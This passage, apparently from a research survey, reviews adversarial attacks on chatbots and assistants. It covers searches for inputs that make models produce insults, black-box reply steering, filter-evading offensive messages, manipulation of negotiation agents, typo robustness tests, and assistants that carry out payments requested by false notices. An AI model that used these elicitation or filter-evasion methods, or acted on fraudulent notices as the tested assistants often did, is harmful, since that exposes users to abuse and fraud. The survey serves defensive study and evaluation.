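Here *g* is the chatbot's reply to the original input *s*, and *a* is a version of *s* with a changed meaning. The penalty is zero only when the chatbot's probability of producing *g* is at least about 1.1 times as high after *s* as after *a*.

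Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss from neural paraphrasing and more than all of the loss from dropped words and dictionary paraphrases. Training on all five harmless edits together also raised the score on unedited conversations to 6.74. Human judges comparing 100 pairs of replies preferred this version in 49 and the original in 28. Training on negation lowered the score on negated inputs, as intended, but judges preferred the original chatbot by 41 to 34. The retrained chatbot answered the advice about grub differently, but it only said, twice in one sentence, that it didn't know how to do that.

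Changing the vocabulary gave some protection without retraining on edited text. When Niu and Bansal built VHRED with a vocabulary of word fragments, splitting "cakes" into "cake" and "s", grammar mistakes lowered its score only from 5.99 to 5.86.

Their second test used a game in which two bots each have a private list and must find the one entry that both lists share. The bots normally succeeded 94% of the time. They still succeeded 82% of the time when the researchers replaced every word of their messages with random words, and 95% when the researchers kept the names of entries and randomized the rest. The bots could make repeated guesses and see each other's guesses, so they hardly needed to converse. Ordinary rewording had no effect on them because they used only the names in each sentence.

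### Searching for a particular insult

In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) asked whether any input could make a chatbot trained on mostly polite conversations abusive. They wrote 200 hostile sentences, such as "shut up", and expanded the list to 1,000 with variants such as "oh shut up". For each sentence, they searched for an input that would make the chatbot say it. The input didn't have to resemble a real question, since a helpful assistant should not insult people whatever they type.

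The search was white-box. Working through the input one position at a time, it used gradients to shortlist 100 words, tried each one and kept the word that made the hostile sentence most probable. It made up to 50 passes through the input in each of ten runs. For a 15-word input, that allows up to 750,000 trials per hostile sentence, far more than an outsider could send to a real service.

The search's success depended on how the chatbot selected its words. At each step, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *greedy decoding*, the chatbot always takes the most probable word. In *sampling*, it draws a word at random according to these probabilities, which makes its replies more varied.

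For sampling, He and Glass counted a hit if the chatbot considered the hostile sentence at least as probable, word for word, as the average real reply. In their loose test, the average over the sentence's words had to reach that level, and in their strict test every word had to. They also ran searches restricted to natural inputs, meaning inputs that a separate language model rated about as likely as ordinary messages. The table gives hit rates for the more easily manipulated of their two designs, trained on Ubuntu support conversations, telephone conversations (Switchboard) or film subtitles (OpenSubtitles):

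| Training data | Greedy decoding | Loose test, any input | Loose test, natural input | Strict test, any input | Strict test, natural input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 57.7% | 49.2% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 60.8% | 29.4% | 9.8% |

The zeros for greedy decoding on Ubuntu are fairly convincing, because the same search found inputs that produced 83% of the ordinary replies on a list. The subtitles contain plenty of abuse, which probably explains the 6.6%.

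A hit under sampling can still be a very unlikely reply. For the Ubuntu chatbot, the required probability was about 1 in 51 per word. A four-word insult also needs a marker that ends the sentence, so if all five items only just reached that level, the chatbot would produce the insult about once in 340 million replies to the same input. Many hits will have been more probable than this. Thousands of similar sentences would also offend a user, but the hit rates don't measure their combined probability.

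He and Glass traced one threat, "i will kill you", to innocent sources. People giving technical support often talk about killing (stopping) processes, and one joked that "your mom might kill you" for wiping her copy of Windows. The chatbot had combined familiar words correctly without learning when the result was unacceptable. On Ubuntu, more than 70% of the hostile sentences that passed the strict test with natural inputs did not appear in the training data, so deleting hostile sentences from the data would not have prevented most of these hits.

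The same researchers then tried to teach chatbots what not to say. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, ran the search for each of 500 hostile sentences. Whenever it found a hit, they adjusted the network to make that sentence less probable after that input, and alternated these adjustments with ordinary training examples. They repeated the whole process 20 times with new searches. To see whether the lesson carried over, they used 500 other hostile sentences that they had kept out of training:

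| Training data and test | Before | After negative training | After adding 2,000 paraphrased insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, strict | 12.6% | 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard, loose | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles, strict | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% |

The improvement carried over to the test sentences, but this was only limited generalization because they closely resembled the training sentences ("are you broken" and "you are broken", for example). Because words such as "you" and "i" occur in many insults, the method also made the chatbots avoid them in ordinary conversation, until He and Glass exempted the most common words from the adjustments.

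### Steering replies from outside

*Say What I Want* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attack in which a program takes a desired reply and writes an input intended to produce it. The researchers first sent 160,000 Twitter posts to a publicly released chatbot and trained the program to generate each post from the chatbot's reply. They then improved the program by reinforcement learning, rewarding inputs that drew replies similar to the target. In an attack, the program writes up to 200 candidate inputs, sends them all to the chatbot and keeps the one that works best.

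*Chat as Expected*, by several of the same researchers, describes a program that starts afresh for each target reply and learns from the chatbot's replies over as many as 50 rounds. This takes more queries per target and, judging by the settings, could take up to about 12,500.

In both studies, an attack counted as successful if the similarity between the chatbot's reply and the target passed a threshold. The researchers measured similarity by averaging the word vectors in each sentence and comparing the averages. At a threshold of 0.5, Liu and colleagues succeeded on roughly 80% to 100% of targets, and the later program succeeded on 85% to 100%.

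Those rates are much less impressive beside the scores for ordinary inputs. The researchers took real replies from Twitter as targets and sent the chatbot the posts that people had actually been replying to. The table compares the average similarity of its replies to the targets:

| Length of target | Original post | *Say What I Want* | *Chat as Expected* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 words | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
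| 4–6 words | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 7–10 words | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

For targets of four or more words, replies to ordinary posts already scored above 0.5 on average, so that threshold counts replies that needed no manipulation as successes for the attack. The crafted inputs did raise the similarity between replies and targets by 0.16 to 0.25. But the similarity measure ignores word order, and replies can score highly even when their content differs from the target's. When the target was "i'm sure she'll be fine", a reply that she would "be a good one" scored 0.946.

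Both programs succeeded more often when the target was a reply the chatbot had already given to another input. Such replies tend to be generic, and many inputs lead to them. The targets were everyday remarks, so the high success rates don't show that an attacker could get abusive replies equally often.

*Chat as Expected* includes a more direct test of bad language, in which the reply only has to contain a chosen word. The program succeeded for 65% of 200 common words and 30% of 50 malicious ones, even though the researchers allowed twice as many rounds for the malicious words and twice as many sampled sentences per round. Based on the average number of rounds, a successful attack used up to about 1,600 queries for a common word and 9,700 for a malicious one. The program learned from the probability the chatbot gave to the target word, which a public service would be unlikely to reveal. A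 reply can also contain a swear word without being abusive, as in one published success where the chatbot used one while declining to eat something.

### Provoking rudeness in a natural conversation

People found inputs that manipulated chatbots by hand before researchers automated the search. *Chat as Expected* recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay soon after release because troublemakers had found inputs that made it post racist and sexist messages.

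Early automatic attacks often relied on strings of nonsense, which a filter can easily catch. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, looked for messages that would fit into a conversation. They used the chatbot model DialoGPT as both attacker and victim in 100 conversations, with the attack on the third turn. A white-box search first found single words that made toxic replies more likely. The attacker then used those words and the conversation so far to generate several candidate messages, and sent the one that toxicity classifiers scored as most toxic.

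Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It was about four times as high for these messages as for ordinary DialoGPT conversation, and roughly 250,000 times as high for the nonsense strings. Crowd workers judged about 20% of the replies toxic. When Mehrabi and colleagues tried to provoke the chatbot themselves, they succeeded about 10% of the time.

The attack was least effective when the program chose the least toxic candidate message, so DialoGPT mainly produced rude replies to rude messages. This makes the result less alarming as a security problem, because the person who receives the insult has usually provoked it. However, Mehrabi and colleagues point out that ordinary users could send similar messages without intending an attack.

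Their defence runs a toxicity classifier on the chatbot's draft reply. If the draft is toxic, the program finds the word in it that most influenced the classifier, then the word in the user's message that did most to produce that word. It masks the user's word, generates a new reply and repeats the process if necessary. Masking one word was usually enough. Crowd workers found the new replies more relevant than those of a simpler defence that changes the subject whenever a draft is toxic, although they rated only 27 conversations for each defence.

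The defence removed every toxic reply, as measured by the classifier that controls the process. This was almost guaranteed, because the program keeps running until that classifier no longer labels the reply toxic. A fairer test used 100,000 prompts that tend to make GPT-2 produce toxic text. A single round of masking reduced toxic outputs by 81% as measured by the same classifier, but by only 31% and 23% as measured by two others. Mehrabi and colleagues expect the method to work poorly on replies that are offensive as a whole but contain no single offensive word.

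In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write offensive messages that a filter would label safe. They collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the filter on part of them, and repeated this twice. Only 1% to 3% of the successful messages contained profanity, compared with 18% of the messages workers wrote when they weren't trying to fool a filter. Workers instead used negation, figures of speech and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows the background.

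After three rounds, the filter scored 67.6 out of 100 (F1) on new messages of this kind, compared with 41.8 for a filter trained on the same number of offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a filter. But the retrained filter's score on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0, and in each new round workers still found 1,000 messages that the latest version missed.

### Bargaining to win

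Negotiation games are scored in points, so researchers can see who gained and who lost without having to judge whether a reply is similar or offensive. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced the game of books, hats and balls in *Deal or No Deal?*, along with the agents that Cheng and colleagues later attacked. When one player ends the conversation, both players separately state the split they think they agreed on. If their statements conflict, both get nothing. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 games between human players, and 80% ended in agreement.

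Lewis and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate those players, and found it too willing to compromise. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second agent, rewarding it for the points it earned in games against a fixed copy of the first. The second agent had therefore practised only against an opponent that bargained more or less like a person.

Cheng and colleagues' attacker also learned by playing, but its reward was its own score minus the target's. If a deal gave both players 7 points, an ordinary agent's reward would be 7, while the attacker's would be 0. If the attacker got 7 points and the target got 3, the attacker's reward would be 4. After each game, training made the attacker's words more likely if the reward had been above average and less likely if it had been below. This black-box attack needs only the target's messages and final choice.

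Cheng and colleagues tested whether sentences that had worked in one game would work in others. They collected closing sentences from games that the attacker had won by a wide margin and inserted them into new games after three normal turns. Against the agent trained by reinforcement learning, the attacker finished 1.19 points behind on average, which was worse than an ordinary opponent's result. A sentence that wins one game can fail in another because the item values and the earlier conversation are different.

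With full access to the target, Cheng and colleagues could choose words to suit each game. Their *reactive* attack changed two words in an ordinary sentence to try to make the target end the negotiation at once and accept a bad split. In one game, the attacker said "i need the balls and fine book", and the target immediately stopped bargaining and gave away everything, losing 10 to 0. In the strongest version, the attacker tried the reactive attack on each turn, then looked for a sentence that would make the target lower its demands in its next message. If neither worked, the attacker sent an ordinary message and tried again on the next turn.

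The table gives average scores over 2,000 games against the agent trained by reinforcement learning. The last column shows the opponent's advantage after the agent had received adversarial training:

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Agent's score | Opponent's advantage | Advantage after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 5.05 | 5.00 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Reused sentences | 5.65 | 6.84 | −1.19 | −2.66 |
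| Learned black-box attack | 7.11 | 4.79 | 2.32 | −1.80 |
| Reactive white-box attack | 8.72 | 3.77 | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| Strongest white-box attack | 8.73 | 2.95 | 5.78 | 3.98 |

Cheng and colleagues state in their abstract that attacks reduced the agent's advantage from 2.68 to −5.76. But 2.68 was its lead over the weaker agent that imitated people. Before the attack, the agent was almost exactly level with an opponent of its own kind.

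### How the attacker won by 9 to 2

In one game, the players had to divide one book, four hats and one ball. The ball was worth 5 to the attacker, and the book and each hat were worth 1. To the target, the ball was worth 4, the book 2 and each hat 1. The attacker opened by asking for the hats and two balls, although there was only one ball. The target replied that it needed the balls and the hat. The attacker then said "take book you get rest", and the target answered "deal".

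The most natural reading is that the attacker would take the book and the target would get everything else, which would have given the target 8 points and the attacker 1. But the target claimed only the book in its final choice, so the attacker received the four hats and the ball and won by 9 to 2. One part of the target's network writes its messages and another makes its final choice, and here the choice did not fit the conversation.

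The result also depended on a rule that Cheng and colleagues had changed. Their attacker received whatever the target had not claimed, without stating a split of its own, so every attacked game ended in agreement. Under the original rules, if the attacker had claimed the book, as it had suggested in its message, its claim would have conflicted with the target's and both would have scored zero. To win 9 to 2, it would have had to predict the target's mistake and claim the hats and the ball.

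Guaranteed agreement also makes the averages harder to compare, because 24% of the games against an ordinary opponent ended without a deal, which gave both sides zero points. In games that ended in a deal, the black-box attack lowered the target's average by nearly 2 points, from about 6.5 to 4.79. Across all games, the average fell only from 5.00 to 4.79.

### Training against the attacker

Cheng and colleagues trained the target adversarially by updating it and the black-box attacker in turn, so that each learned to beat the other's latest version. The attacker had outscored the target by 2.32 points before this training, but trailed it by 1.80 afterwards. The target also reached agreement with a normal opponent more often, in 92% of games instead of 76%, and its average score rose from 5.00 to 6.64.

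Protection against white-box attacks was much weaker. The strongest one still finished 3.98 points ahead, and the reactive attack lost less than half a point of its advantage. The black-box result is also less decisive than the average suggests, because the attacker still outscored the hardened agent in 63% of games. Since all scores are whole numbers, the attacker's defeats must have averaged about 6.5 points or more for it to trail by 1.80 on average. A new attacker trained from scratch against the finished agent might have learned to avoid those heavy defeats, but Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they trained one.

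## Do present-day chatbots still change their answers when the wording changes?

The chatbots in those early experiments learned from small collections of conversations, so a misspelling could easily be new to them. Large language models are trained on text that includes plenty of typos, so they usually understand "cancle my flihgt". *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), which tests language models on messy patient accounts, reports that they handle slang and typos better than earlier systems, although rare dialect phrases and irrelevant details can still mislead them. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) saw the same change when they prepared misspelt requests for *AgentRobustBench*, a test of assistants that use software tools. They had to generate the typos with an older model because stronger ones tended to correct the text silently or refuse to add mistakes.

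The errors that remain can do more harm, because chatbots now give medical advice, change bookings and send payments. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a programmer can review a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, whereas a customer-service chatbot often acts without review. An assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful for coding but unacceptable for customer service.

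Only some of these errors involve an attack on the wording. A customer who types "cancle" adds random noise. Someone who keeps rephrasing a question, without changing its meaning, until the assistant misreads it has found an adversarial example in the strict sense. A scammer whose false notice leads the assistant to send a payment has changed the information the assistant has, so the right response changes too. Attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules are a separate problem, since they ask for an answer the chatbot should refuse to give however the request is worded.

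### Typos and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. They introduced word-level errors (typos, missing minor words, split or merged words, extra spaces), put stray characters around the question, added phrases such as emotional remarks, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the kinds most likely to damage the meaning. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the cases judged.

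The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for five of the eight models:

| Model | Word-level errors | Stray characters | Added phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

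These figures overstate the effect of a typical slip, because each one is for the most damaging change in its group. In a separate trial of typos, missing words and extra spaces, Claude lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned step by step first. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. The paraphrases may also have been unusually easy to read. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o could have made the language more standard when it rewrote the text. If so, the small losses are weak evidence of how models handle odd human phrasing.

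A small loss of accuracy can hide a larger number of changed answers, since some rewordings turn wrong answers into right ones. To measure this, the researchers score each answer *Y* as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and split the variance:

Var(*Y*) = *V*(questions) + *V*(wording)

The first term measures how much average accuracy differs between questions, and the second measures how much answers to the same question vary with its wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in only two of the four. The variance of the eight answers is 0.1875. The difference between the questions contributes 0.0625, and the wording of the second question contributes 0.125, or two-thirds of the total.

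Romanou and colleagues attributed about half of the variation to wording for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers asked each version only once, and a model can also answer differently when it gets exactly the same question twice.

Typos reduce performance more on some tasks than on others. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 90% of 100 school-level mathematics problems when it reasoned step by step, but 70% after the researchers introduced swapped-letter typos. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but larger or newer models are not necessarily more resistant to typos. *LANTERN* (2026) found moderate losses from minor typos and no consistent advantage for larger models.

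Other tests found no clear effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presented dilemmas such as steady rain falling on an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased dilemmas, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living creature first. The researchers had discarded every paraphrase that either of two automatic judges rejected, and they caution that other rewordings might have an effect.

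### Assistants that serve customers

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One of their two tests was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an assistant talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the way people really type, with abbreviations, fragments and minor typos. The researchers then calculated

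robustness = min(accuracy on rewritten tasks / accuracy on originals, 1)

An assistant that completed 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the rewritten ones would score 0.9.

Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks. The same kind of rewriting caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading is unlikely to do much damage. On an open-ended task, the same misreading can lead the assistant to run the wrong search, and later steps build on the mistake.

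The airline result rests on only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out 24 that contained errors. The score also treats chance variation unevenly, since it falls if an assistant happens to do worse on the rewritten tasks but stays at 1 if the assistant happens to do better. This matters because the assistants often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another with identical wording.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, mostly small open ones but also OpenAI's o4-mini, on single requests that each required using the right tool. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading information about the tools lowered it by roughly 40%, and temporary tool failures by roughly 30%. Typos can still cause failures. In one reported case, an assistant copied a user's misspelling into the name of a tool, and the program crashed because no such tool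 existed.

The developer's wording can matter more than the customer's. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) compared several wordings of the same instructions. On graph problems, how often the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 used a tool varied by 99 percentage points between wordings. The difference disappeared when every version ended with the same sentence instead of its own clause about the answer format. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference shrank from 69 points to 9, but for Phi-4 it shrank only from 34 to 31. In at least some models, a single clause can therefore cause what looks like general sensitivity to phrasing.

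Customers also differ in how they behave. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulated people who grew impatient, wandered off the subject or sent half-finished messages. GPT-4.1-mini lost very little accuracy, while the effect on other models varied, and not simply with their size. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) has 14 kinds of simulated customer, including one who gives a wrong booking detail and corrects it in the next message. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers on τ-bench behave differently from human ones.

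### Patient messages

Health facilities already use language models to draft clinical notes and sort patients' messages, according to MIT News. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a message affects the advice given by GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

The researchers started with 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions tied to one sex, then changed each text in nine ways. A simple program added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalisation. Llama 3 swapped or removed references to gender and rewrote messages in hesitant or dramatic language. It was also used to label whether each of the models' replies advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a further resource such as a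 test.

A model can give different advice on the same message, so the researchers also resubmitted the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without rewording. The table shows the additional changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column shows cases in which a model switched to advising self-care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more than that.

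| Change to the message | Any change in self-care advice | Wrong switch to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so the altered messages must also have led the models to correct some of their earlier mistakes. The new errors could still harm patients whom the models wrongly tell to stay at home. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

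The results for typos, spaces and capitals are the clearest evidence, because those edits don't change the symptoms described. The results for dramatic rewriting are harder to interpret, because it made the cancer messages about 15% longer and a doctor might also react differently to a patient who sounds more distressed. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) was designed to address the question of how doctors react by collecting decisions on altered cases from both clinicians and models.

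Gourabathina and colleagues also ran simulated consultations based on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every type of edit, whether the model talked with the patient or read a written summary. Surprisingly, capital letters and a change of gender reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. Part of the drop may come from something else the altered runs had in common, though the study does not identify such a cause.

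All four models are now old. A more recent study, *Green Shielding* (2026), found that adding an anxious sentence or telling the case in the first person had a meaningful effect on performance on medical questions, though a smaller one than changing the content or format.

### Rewording on purpose

The researchers in these tests chose their edits without looking at the model's answers, but an attacker can keep trying wordings until one works. Good average results therefore don't rule out a successful attack. If each paraphrase of a question had a 2% chance of producing a wrong answer, independently of the others, a test with one paraphrase per question would find errors 2% of the time, but someone who tried 50 would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The true figure could be much lower because real paraphrases are not independent, and a model that answers one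 correctly may answer all 50 correctly.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly criticizes existing tests for usually choosing paraphrases that are faithful and varied rather than ones likely to expose errors. *SECA* (2025) does search for wording that causes errors. It uses a language model to propose equivalent versions of an exam question, then looks for fluent ones that make the target model hallucinate, or confidently give an answer with false content.

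Such an attack counts as an adversarial example only if the reworded question means the same as the original. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) sets strict conditions for this. Each version must imply the other, the new one may not drop key information or add irrelevant details, and both must have the same correct answer. Asking for a ratio instead of a percentage share fails this test. Some successful attacks on detectors would probably fail it too, including the one that changed "Despite" to "Given". Because a language model applies these conditions, people need to check its decisions as well.

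### Acting on false notices

An assistant can understand every word of a message and still do harm by acting on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Belief* using 196 false notices, which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote as if from various organisations, most of them invented. Of these, 79 asked for payments or login details, and 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. For each false notice, GPT-4o then wrote a user's request to act on it, a genuine notice from the same organisation, and a harmless request to accompany the genuine notice.

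In one published pair written for training, the fake notice announces a sudden two-week university closure and tells students to reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. The genuine notice says registration is open for a volunteer fair. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the test items and agreed that 48 of the notices made a false claim and 48 had a harmless counterpart.

In the main test, the assistant first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to act, using simulated tools that could submit forms, make payments, send messages or add calendar events. Kanaan and colleagues counted a harmful action only if the assistant issued a complete command containing the damaging details. They also tried the test without the rating, and with a short warning that urgent deadlines and requests for payment are common in fraud:

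| Model | False notices: no rating | False notices: rating first | False notices: rating and warning | Genuine notices: rating first | Genuine notices: rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
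| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The models often acted on notices that they had just rated as untrustworthy. Among notices rated 3 or lower, the rate of harmful action ranged from 27% for Gemini to 99% for Qwen3. The rate was 15 percentage points higher on average when the models were not asked for a rating. An assistant would not normally rate each message first, so the no-rating column is probably closer to its default behaviour.

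Gemini, the only recent model of the five, refused every false request for money or login details but acted on 48% of the other false notices. Those cases are harder to judge, because an assistant asked to put a changed meeting place in a user's calendar may have no way of knowing that the notice is false. The experiment also counts an action as harmful even if the assistant warned the user while carrying it out. But the low ratings of these notices, which averaged 1.7 out of 7 for Gemini, suggest that the models had some grounds for checking first.

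Kanaan and colleagues also found that wording changed the assistants' credibility ratings much more than their behaviour. When they added spelling mistakes, generic greetings, urgent phrases and excessive capitals to the notices, but kept the claims and the requested actions, the average rating fell by almost a full point, while harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The assistants also rated the invented notices about one point higher than real scam text messages, yet acted on both about equally often.

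The user's request had a much larger effect. When users forwarded the notice and its details and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. For Gemini, they fell from 28% to 1%. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the assistants had mostly become less likely to act at all.

The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3, but it had a similar drawback. For Gemini, it prevented about 43 of 196 harmful actions and about 80 legitimate ones. Longer messages that added an example of misleading content, and in some versions a rebuttal, worked no better. Reminding the assistant of its own rating lowered harmful actions by 16 points on average, about as much as the warning did.

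Kanaan and colleagues also trained two of the models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action. They tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. For comparison, they gave other copies the same amount of training on genuine notices only. With the rating question first, harmful actions changed as follows:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on both |
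|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 78% | 97% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 87% | 99% | 16% |

Training on genuine notices alone made the assistants more willing to carry out harmful requests. Training on both genuine and harmful notices protected them much better, although Gemma then completed only 84% of legitimate requests, compared with 99% when trained on genuine notices alone. The protection also depended heavily on the rating question. Without that question, the trained Llama model still acted on 71% of the attacks and Gemma on 44%, and Llama's result varied widely between training runs.

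## Do laboratory success rates predict what would happen in use?

To do harm on a platform, an altered false story has to keep its message, convince readers and get past the filter with only the access its author really has. Most tests of whether an alteration changes a detector's decision assume these conditions are met, but some researchers have checked them.

### Does the altered text still say the same thing?

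Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of BODEGA's altered texts, the 20 highest-scoring from each task. They judged that 66 (82.5%) kept enough of the original meaning for the label to remain valid. Of the other 14, eight were rumours, five were fact-checking texts and one was a hyperpartisan article. All 80 came from a strong attack program, BERT-ATTACK, working against the weakest detector. The share that kept their meaning is probably lower among typical successful attacks.

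In one of the fact-checking failures, the program altered a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film, changing the year to 1987. The evidence supplied with the claim still gave 1986, so the altered claim was false. If the detector had correctly accepted the original, it was right to change its decision, but the benchmark recorded a successful attack.

Film reviews are a standard test for these programs, but small changes are less likely to make their labels wrong. A reviewer's opinion usually runs through the whole text, so a wrong year doesn't change it, whereas the year may be essential to a factual claim. In news articles, the effect of a wrong detail depends on what the label means. When the program changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in a hyperpartisan article, Przybyła and colleagues counted the change as harmless because the rest of the article kept its slant, though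 a fact-checker would have called it an error.

The 2024 competition provides a larger check. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues took 100 successful attacks per team on the hardened fact-checking detector and asked people whether each altered text still had its original meaning. The last column of this table multiplies each team's success rate by the share of its texts that passed:

| Team | Decisions changed | Automatic similarity in meaning | Meaning kept, according to people | Decisions changed with meaning kept |
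|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

Automatic similarity scores and human judges ranked the six teams in almost unrelated orders (rank correlation 0.09). TextTrojaners came second on the automatic measure and last with the judges. Its program chose replacement words that fit the surrounding sentence, even if they changed the meaning. A program that compares whole sentences still rates a sentence with one wrong name or date as very similar to the original. SINAI, by contrast, only swapped letters for lookalikes, so its words stayed the same.

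The judges followed strict instructions to count a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning. One competitor and one organiser judged each pair, and another organiser settled disagreements, so the judges were not fully independent. Initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The organisers had chosen fact-checking because small edits matter most there, so the gap between the two measures is probably narrower on other tasks.

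Przybyła, McGill and Saggion had two linguists compare 350 outputs of TREPAT, the program that takes its edits from a language model, with those of the best rival program. Where the linguists had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. When both had a preference, they agreed 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The comparison shows that TREPAT did better than programs that swap single words, but the version the linguists preferred may still have changed the meaning. One rival edit replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", so even an inaccurate alternative could have been closer to the original.

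### Do readers notice?

Developers of attack programs have often reported that people accept the altered texts, but their checks tend to be small. Jin and colleagues used two judges per task to evaluate TextFooler. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) used three per text, and they correctly labeled 94% of altered film reviews and 91% of altered entailment examples.

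Larger studies by researchers who were not promoting a new attack have been less favourable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested TextFooler and the Genetic program, using 100 successful attacks for each combination of program and dataset. Ten crowd workers rated whether the changes to each example preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had set for a valid attack. They suspect that earlier studies got better ratings because they asked whether two texts were "similar", and people tend to say yes when most of the words match.

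In a separate test, workers judged whether single sentences from film reviews were real or computer-altered. They marked 57% of TextFooler's sentences as altered, but also 19% of the untouched ones. Some of the edits were obvious, such as TextFooler's change from "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's rules stricter. Each substitute had to be much closer in meaning to the original word, the whole text had to score at least 0.98 for similarity, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and workers' accuracy at telling real from altered sentences fell from 69% to 59%. But the attack's success rate fell from between 85% and 95%, depending on the dataset, to between 5% and 15%.

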